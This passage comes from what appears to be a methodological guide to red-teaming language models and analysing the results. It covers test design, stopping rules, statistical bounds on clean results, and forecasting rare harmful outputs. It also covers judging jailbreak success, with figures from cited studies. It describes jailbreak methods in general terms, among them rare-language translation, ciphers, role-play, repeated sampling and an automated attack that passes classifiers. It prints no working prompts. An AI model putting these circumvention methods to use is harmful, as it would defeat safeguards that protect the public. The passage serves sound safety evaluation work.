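With ten requests per combination and up to thirty messages per request, she might need 194,400 messages. A fourth language would add another 216 combinations.

Some combinations make no sense and can be removed. Employees use four of the routes and outsiders use the other two. If only employees want the bank email or the invoice, and only outsiders pursue the other two goals, 180 combinations remain, 144 for employees and 36 for outsiders.

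That is still a lot of work for a small team. Software testers often settle for testing every pair of values together at least once. Employees then need 12 combinations, because each of the four routes has to occur with each of the three languages, and 12 are enough to cover all the other pairs too. Outsiders need 9, so 21 combinations cover every pair in the grid. They can still miss a failure that requires three particular values, such as a concealed request, written in Welsh, inside a scanned page.

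Suppose the tester can pay for 200 hours of attacks. She could first spend four hours on each of the 21 combinations, which takes 84 hours. The time should be equal because otherwise she couldn't tell a weak spot from one that was searched for longer. She could then spend 60 hours on the five combinations where success would do the most harm or where the attackers came closest to succeeding. Another 36 hours could go to attack methods that the developer had not used in building the safeguards. The last 20 could go to people who have never seen the grid, since it contains only what she thought of. She should report each stage separately, because a pooled success rate would mostly reflect how she divided the hours.

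The developer should hold back whole families of attack from training, such as everything that relies on translation. If it holds back a random tenth of its prompts, many will be near-copies of prompts it trained on, and the safeguard will look better than it is. A held-out family also works only once, because after the developer has studied and fixed the failures, the safeguard has been designed with that family in mind. Even an unused family consists of attacks that somebody already knew about, so the tester still needs an adaptive search.

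She also needs to measure diversity, because fifty successful attacks may exploit fifty weaknesses or only one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* scores novelty by distance from the starting prompts and from public attack patterns. This score is quick to calculate, but two prompts that look nothing alike may work for the same reason. For a few dozen successes, it is probably better for two people to group the attacks by what seems to have made each one work, then count the groups.

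### When to stop

Some of the exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed end after a fixed number of queries, and others end when the results stabilize. A fixed limit is easy to plan for, but reaching it doesn't show how much is left to find.

A statistical technique that I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing offers a partial answer. Suppose the tester sorts 40 successful attacks by method and finds that six methods occurred exactly once. If the attacks were put in random order, the chance that the last one used a method not seen in the other 39 would be 6/40. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will use a new method is therefore 6/40, or 15%. In general, with *s* methods seen once among *n* successes, the estimate is *s*/*n*.

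Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this to software releases. They call *s*/*n* a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody found in testing, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples of 25 reports and 11% of samples of 100. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which concerns a different search problem, also notes that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone can halt too early when the sample is small.

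The estimate also depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast reports from real users with fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software. *s*/*n* describes what users will meet when it is based on their reports, but only what the program would find next when it is based on fuzzing. A red team's 15% is like the fuzzing estimate, since it describes further successes by the same people using the same approach. Fraudsters might use methods that this team would never try.

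Adaptive search causes another problem, because people repeat what works. If one attacker finds a single method and uses it 40 times, no method occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero, even though the team has barely searched. Counting each method once per attacker helps. If no attack succeeds, *n* is zero and the tester can't calculate the estimate.

So she shouldn't stop on this number alone. Before the test starts, she could decide to continue until every chosen combination has had its minimum time and the last 30 hours have produced no new method. She could then bring in a different kind of searcher for a day, such as a crowd if she has used experts. If the newcomers quickly find a new method, the first team had run out of ideas, and the search should continue. If the money runs out first, she should give that as the reason she stopped.

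## Calculating what a clean result proves

When no attack succeeds, the tester can still calculate how often the system might fail. The simplest calculation assumes that her requests are independent random draws from a larger collection and that the judge makes no mistakes.

### From no failures to an upper limit

Let *p* be the share of requests in the collection that the system would answer harmfully. One randomly drawn request gets a harmless response with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* such requests all get harmless responses with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1% and the tester sends 100 requests, the system passes the test with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

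Her upper limit for *p* is the failure rate at which a clean result has only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A single failure among the 520 would raise it to about 0.9%.

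A 95% limit means only that a system with a higher failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, as readers often assume. A system with a somewhat lower rate may pass often. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 520 requests is 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or 59.4%. That system would still give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. The tester would need 2,995 requests to bring the system's chance of passing below 5%.

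*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to many answers to one fixed prompt. A clean result then puts an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt, but not for any other. The paper also uses a two-sided interval, which divides the 5% between rates that are too high and rates that are too low. For 520 trials, this raises the upper limit from 0.57% to 0.71%, so testers should state which version they used.

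### How far a clean result should change a belief

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot may care less about an upper limit than about how much the result should change their mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One is that the system has a worrying failure rate, *p*. The other is that it has an acceptable rate, which she usually sets at half of *p*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

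[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a reader who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the system was the worse one should lower that to about 44%. With a worrying rate of one in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance falls to about 7%.

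Kaur turns the formula round to find how many independent prompts a clean test needs.

| What the clean test should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Pass the worse system less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
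| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each column is a worrying failure rate. Whenever the rate falls tenfold, the test has to grow about tenfold.

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. A clean result on AdvBench can't shift them that far even in the first column, where it can shift them tenfold.

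Kaur also calculates how rare a failure must be before no feasible test of this kind would help. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, she wants developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other evidence. She doesn't claim that help with any particular weapon is that rare, since nobody has measured those rates well.

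Where the boundary falls depends on Kaur's choices. A company willing to pay for a million trials would lower it tenfold. It would also fall by half if the tester compared the worse system with a perfectly safe one instead of one that fails half as often. Whatever the choices, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, wrote the preprint alone. She calls the mathematics elementary, and a reader can check every entry in the table with a calculator, but the failure rates at the top of the table are assumptions.

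She states that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. This is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer system. The worse one would be expected to fail about five times. At a rate of one in 1,000, a clean result lowers the probability that the system is the worse one from 50% to 44%, while a single failure raises it from 50% to 61%, so the failure is the stronger evidence.

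Comparing two systems takes more prompts than testing one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the systems fail equally often.

### A larger test of the wrong requests

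A clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of requests tested, however many the tester sends. Suppose she generates 52,000 blunt requests for fraud emails and the chatbot refuses them all. Her upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.006%, a hundredth of the limit from 520 requests. But if only a tenth of real fraud attempts are this blunt, she has learned almost nothing about the rest, and the chatbot could still be helping with 90% of real attempts. A clean test of 300 requests drawn at random from real fraud attempts would give a higher limit, 1%, but that limit would apply to all the attempts the company wants to stop.

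### Near-copies and campaigns

The formulas also treat every request as new evidence, which near-copies are not. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry about as much information. If the requests come in families of average size *m*, it is

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are. It is 0 if one result in a family says nothing about the others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With 520 requests in families of ten and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 274, and the upper limit roughly doubles to 1.1%. With families of 25 it is 153, and the limit is about 2%. If *ρ* were 1, the 520 requests in families of ten would amount to 52 trials, with a limit of 5.6%. Golchin and Wetter's removal of near-duplicates from AdvBench, described earlier, left 207 requests,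 which would give 1.4%.

These adjusted limits are approximate. Kaur recommends publishing the exact limit for the full count alongside a limit from a model that lets the failure rate vary between families. A clean test can't be used to estimate *ρ* because there are no failures to compare. The tester has to estimate it from an earlier version of the system that did fail, or assume a high value to be safe.

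An adaptive attack is a more extreme case, because the hundred messages an expert might send in one are not independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different person, or an automated attacker with a new random start, and neither could know what happened in the first. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial, which here would inflate *n* a hundredfold.

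After one trial with no failures, the upper limit on the system's failure rate is 95%, which is useless. A good team's failure to break the system can still be strong evidence of safety, but only if the team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system.

### Positive controls

To find out whether a test would detect a weakness, the tester needs a positive control, which is a system known to have that weakness.

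Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It may succeed against a safe system by, for example, finding a flaw too minor to matter. The team therefore fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so if it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the odds were even before the test, the probability that the system is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%.

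Suppose another team also gets through to 90% of unsafe systems, but to 85% of safe ones too. It then fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 15% of safe ones, so a failure lowers the odds that a system is unsafe only by a factor of 1.5. Even five independent failures by this team would be slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure by the other team. Both teams have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone doesn't show how much a clean result proves.

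Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the argument. Real ones are hard to get because, she writes, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Testing only a few controls also leaves the success rate uncertain. If a team breaks nine out of ten, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of two instead of nine.

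The choice of control matters at least as much. Anyone can break a model with all its safeguards removed, so doing that doesn't show that the team could find a subtle flaw. A better control would be an older version of the product, with a weakness that the developer has since fixed and the team has never heard of. The tester also needs a system she considers acceptable, to learn how often the team "succeeds" when it shouldn't. If she can't measure that rate, she can assume it is high, which makes her estimate of the evidence cautious.

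### Trying the same request again

In the examples so far, each request has received one response. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same request again and get a different answer. As the first section showed, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

An average success rate for single tries doesn't show how much repeated tries will raise it. Imagine two systems that each answer 20% of harmful requests on the first try. One only ever answers the same fifth of the requests, so repeating them changes nothing. The other has a 20% chance of answering any request each time it is asked, so after 49 tries at each, it will have answered practically all of them.

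Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast within the same models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) under 49 different settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. Some settings changed the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while more of the others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

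They then checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. They sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another research group had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model, using about 50 attempts, and below 60% for many of the others. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 83% also overstates how often the model gave harmful help, because the requests were the 160 discussed earlier, many of which a model may answer without breaking any rule. Still, the comparison suggests that anyone who reports the best of *K* attempts with a jailbreak should also report the best of *K* attempts without it.

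Newer models show the same effect over more tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 StrongREJECT requests without a jailbreak to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74.0% had done so at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of tries also changed which model looked safer, since Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but not after 1,000 samples.

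With that many samples, even very rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make about 63% of the requests look like successes. Also, few fraudsters would send one message 10,000 times when rewording it may work sooner. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. The most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that chance to 19%.

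The tester should therefore base the number of tries on her threat model. If her fraudster sends at most thirty messages for each goal, she can report the success rate after one, ten and thirty tries. The 10,000-try figure is more relevant to a company worried about thousands of people making similar requests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of a few thousand requests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from requests that did not cause one. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the team tested the company's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models.

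Two refused requests may have come unequally close to succeeding. Each request has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour, which may be one in a thousand for one refused request and one in a billion for another. A forecast can extend the pattern in these probabilities from the riskiest requests in the test to the even riskier ones that a larger collection would contain.

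To do this, they convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that such points often lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the points and extend it. If the test had 1,000 requests, they can read the extended line at one in 100,000 to predict the score of the riskiest request among 100,000.

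For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

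Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. A model can give the same help in other words, so the true probability of harmful help could be higher. A smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

The method assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also never tried the method on a deployment more than a thousand times as large as the test.

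Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. In one example, they used 250 prompts to predict the riskiest of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example to show a large error, and the behaviour they measured, beginning a reply with an offensive word, is very different from helping with a weapon. But because all eleven errors were underestimates, a developer has reason to assume the forecast is too low until she has checked it on her own data.

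Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors partly to tails that don't follow a straight line and partly to kinds of request missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. If the missing prompts are of a different kind, the scores of ordinary prompts may not indicate that they exist. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two collections of requests can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, so it isn't enough to check that a test set looks like the deployment traffic on average.

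Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result. They used estimates from 30% of a set of paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and the random split could put paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

Their larger contribution is a way to measure the probabilities that such forecasts need with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models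 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the inputs to the same forecasts.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates carry no guarantee. Their method searches for harmful answers to a given prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The chance of harm is guaranteed to be at least this total, so the method can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

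### From 10,000 prompts to a million requests

Suppose the tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the requests attackers send, gets one response to each, and sees no harmful answer. By the rule of three, her upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. Among a million such requests, the company could expect up to about 300 harmful answers.

To do better than this limit, she needs the elicitation probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of her 10,000 requests has a chance of one in 10,000, or 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the tenth riskiest has a chance of 10<sup>−5</sup>. The tenth riskiest of 10,000 is roughly the riskiest of 1,000, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplied the exponent by 0.8. On the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.8 again. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should then have a chance of 10<sup>−3.2</sup>,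 and the riskiest of a million 10<sup>−2.56</sup>, or about one in 360. Jones and colleagues would use all ten of the highest scores, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

An attacker who sent that one request 250 times would have an even chance of success. If the line also describes the less risky requests, and attackers send each of the million requests once, the probabilities add up to about 0.08, so the company would have roughly an 8% chance of giving any harmful answer. That is far more reassuring than a limit of 300.

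But suppose one attacker in 100,000 uses a disguise that works half the time. A million requests would include about ten of these, and about five would succeed. Her test would have had about a 90% chance of missing the disguise, and the forecast would still have been 0.08. If somebody then posts the disguise online and one attacker in 100 copies it, a million requests will produce about 5,000 harmful answers. The limit of 300 applied only to the mix of requests that attackers were sending when she drew her sample.

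### Facts to publish with a clean result

Kaur offers a 22-item template for reporting a clean result. In her preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, only one result gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate, and none described how far the trials depended on each other.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether harmful results are counted per prompt or per response. It reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

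The table below lists the most useful items from the template and adds the number of attempts per goal, which Chouldechova and colleagues often found unclear in published work. Its entries describe the 500 blunt requests from the first section, assuming families of ten with *ρ* = 0.1. The tester should attach any instructions she gave to a red team.

| Fact | Entry for the 500-request test |
|---|---|
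| Attacker | Someone who asks once, in plain English, and gives up |
| Source of the requests | Written by the tester, not sampled from real misuse |
| Procedure | Fixed list, no adaptation |
| Unit of counting | One request |
| Trials and failures | 500 and 0 |
| Attempts per request | 1 |
| Effective sample size | About 263 |
| 95% upper limit, one-sided | 0.6%, or about 1.1% allowing for near-copies |
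| Failure rate she set out to exclude | None chosen in advance |
| Success against a known weak system | Not tested |
| Success against an acceptable system | Not tested |

A tester should choose the failure rate she wants to rule out before she runs the test, because afterwards she could pick one that her result happens to rule out. If she suspects that the true rate is too low for any affordable test to detect, Kaur recommends that the tester say so and name the other evidence she is relying on.

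## Judging whether an answer would help an attacker

The calculations in the last section hold only if the judge makes no mistakes, and some judges make many. The simplest kind searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and records a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used one to score eight jailbreaks on three small models. One jailbreak translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. The phrase-matching judge gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while a language model that rated how useful the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest.

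Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. An answer that isn't a refusal can also be too vague to act on, contain an error that ruins the plan, or repeat what a search engine would find in a minute.

Phrase matching can miss successes too. For a jailbreak based on persuasion, it counted 92% of requests as successes on one model, while the language-model judge counted 100%. Presumably some answers opened with an apology and then gave help anyway. A third judge, a trained classifier, put the translation attack's success rate at 62.7%, but gave 0% to an attack using fictional scenes that the language-model judge put at 37.3%. So the judges differ in more than strictness. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right except on the answers they read themselves.

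### StrongREJECT's scoring method

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time. The earlier paper had printed the opening of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. The attempts to reproduce this produced mostly empty or incoherent answers, and the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

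Their alternative was StrongREJECT, which combines a set of requests with a scoring method. A language model reads the base request and the response, and decides whether the response is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and a program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*)/2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0 however detailed it is. A response that rates 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

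To check the method, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the human ratings by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. HarmBench's trained classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT, so the improvement came from judging the content of answers, which several methods can do.

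StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is true, and a convincing answer may be false. A perfect score also doesn't show that the attacker needed the model, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the answers easy to grade and safe to publish.

### Jailbreaks that damage the answers

Souly and colleagues suspected that many answers to jailbroken requests were useless because the jailbreaks made the models perform worse. A guarded model may also answer badly because it is unwilling to help, so they ran two experiments in which unwillingness could not explain a bad answer. In one, they sent jailbroken requests to a model without safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals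 in guarded models tended to produce worse answers.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, by instruction or by further training, and then jailbroke them. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*)/*B*. A model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 47% has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

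The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was highest for an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. Because *J* covers only the questions answered, testers need both *J* and the share of questions answered. With a starting accuracy of 94%, a jailbreak that gets answers to a fifth of the questions without reducing accuracy yields correct answers to 19% of all questions. One that always gets an answer but halves accuracy yields correct answers to 47%.

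Since these refusals were artificial, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs. This made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without extra training. Some jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

They found that larger models lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that among Anthropic's newer models, the stronger ones lost less. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort set to maximum, lost 7.7%. The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 put the text into a cipher, which stronger models were better at decoding. But if a jailbreak drops a detail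 when it rewrites the question, even a stronger model can't recover it.

An attacker can choose a jailbreak that harms the model's answers less than average. On three models, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks to make answers worse. Their evidence is strongest for short questions, because all five question sets were multiple choice. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals fell by an average of 40% under some of the same jailbreaks. A developer who wants to count this loss as protection against misuse should measure it with the best attack she knows, on the kind of task she is worried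 about.

### Checking facts and extracting evidence

Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that looks helpful but is deliberately wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 such answers and gave them to several judges. StrongREJECT's method counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and four other judges counted between 57.1% and 81.8%. Wu and colleagues' own judge, SEAV, counted 42.2%. Nobody checked each answer for errors, so some may have been accidentally right.

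SEAV divides an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. It then identifies which steps depend on others and checks that they come in a workable order. A language model combines these findings into a score. Checking the order matters because correct steps can be useless in the wrong order. In a test that put the steps of ordinary how-to guides in an impossible order, StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 61.0% for SEAV.

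Wu and colleagues then used SEAV on multi-step answers that four public datasets had labelled as successes. It rejected 26 of 51 in one dataset, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of 77 in the fourth. These counts measure disagreement with the original labels, since no independent expert decided which judgements were right.

SEAV's advantage seems to be limited to plausible falsehoods. On 262 human-labeled answers, it was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.0% for StrongREJECT's much cheaper method. SEAV needs about eight model calls per answer, and scoring 1,000 answers costs roughly $200. It also doesn't systematically check for missing detail, so an instruction as vague as "drill a hole" can pass. Changing the search tool made less than a percentage point of difference. But with another search tool and another judge model, the share of deliberately wrong answers that passed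 fell from 42.2% to 18.2%, even though Wu and colleagues describe their results as stable across the search tools and judge models they tried.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: jailbreaks surround answers with role-play, disclaimers and other distractions. Its judge, also called JailMeter, splits an answer into pieces and keeps only those that bear on the original request. It revises this set of pieces until the selection stops improving, then judges from the selected text alone whether the answer is complete. On 330 human-labelled answers from GPT-4o mini, none containing an obvious refusal, it was right 97.27% of the time.

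Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 73 of the 330 answers were successes. One judge in the comparison rejected every answer and was still right 77.88% of the time. StrongREJECT's method had an accuracy of 80.89% but identified only 25.71% of the successes. The same method identified every success in Wu and colleagues' set of 262 answers. The two groups used different judge models, answers and labelling standards, so readers can infer very little about a tester's error rates from the fact that she used StrongREJECT.

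Huang and colleagues also made both the judge and the labels. Their standard covers whether an answer is complete and on topic, but not whether it is correct, so JailMeter's 97% doesn't show that it would detect false instructions.

### How judge errors change a success rate

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts a result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. If the true success rate is *a* and each request gets one response, the measured rate will on average be

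expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
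| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. A company that saw only the last row would conclude that A was safer.

Real judges do treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper whose judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge found that an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

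If the tester knows the error rates, she can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

*a* = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both of which equal 50%. But she has to use the judge's error rates for each system separately. If she had measured the judge only on system A and applied those rates to B, she would have put B's success rate at 73%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

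False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected measured ASR is then nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. A developer might spend weeks fixing weaknesses that don't exist.

The formula covers one response per request. When a test counts the best of many responses, false positives add up. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Phrase matching counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them. The researchers recommend checking the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best response, because error rates for single responses don't apply to it.

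### Building and checking a rubric

A rubric is a written list of what an answer must contain and which mistakes disqualify it. Its writer should understand the crime and finish the rubric before seeing any answers. Otherwise, she may adjust the standard to fit what the model produced. For the phishing request, a bank's fraud investigator might split the threat model's success criterion into separate items and disqualify any message that warns the reader about phishing.

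Writing criteria for each request takes longer than using one general prompt, but it makes judges more consistent. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such criteria reduced the variance between automated judges by at least 76%.

The rubric also has to match the attacker in the threat model. A wrong temperature in a chemical procedure may stop a novice, but a chemist would notice it and carry on. For some requests, a developer may want to count any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge based on correctness understates the problem in those cases. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two standards by reporting both how often the model engages with the request and how often its answer would help the attacker.

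The score is more informative when compared with the scores of two other answers to the same request, one from the model without its safeguards and one that a person put together in an hour of web searching. Suppose the jailbroken answer meets three of the investigator's ten criteria, the unguarded model's answer meets eight, and the web searcher's meets six. The jailbreak got past the refusal, but the fraudster would have done better with a search engine. The developer can also see from the gap between three and eight that a jailbreak that weakened the model's answer less could be much more harmful. Outside testers can rarely make this comparison, which is why Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training.

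Reviewers should score the answers without knowing which system, attack or source produced them. Before they start, someone else has to decode any ciphers, remove leftover role-play and shuffle the answers. Two reviewers should work separately, and the tester should publish how often they disagreed. The experts who checked answers for *Intent Laundering* often disagreed about practicality, so one reviewer's opinion is a weak standard for evaluating a judge.

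Experts can't read every answer, so most tests will still need an automated judge. Suppose the judge counts 100 of 1,000 answers as successes. Reviewers read all 100 and confirm 60. They also read a random 150 of the other 900 and find three successes, or 2%, which suggests that the judge missed about 18. The corrected success rate is then 7.8% (78 in 1,000), compared with the judge's 10%. By this estimate, the judge catches about 77% of real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly counts about 4% of failures as successes (its false positive rate).

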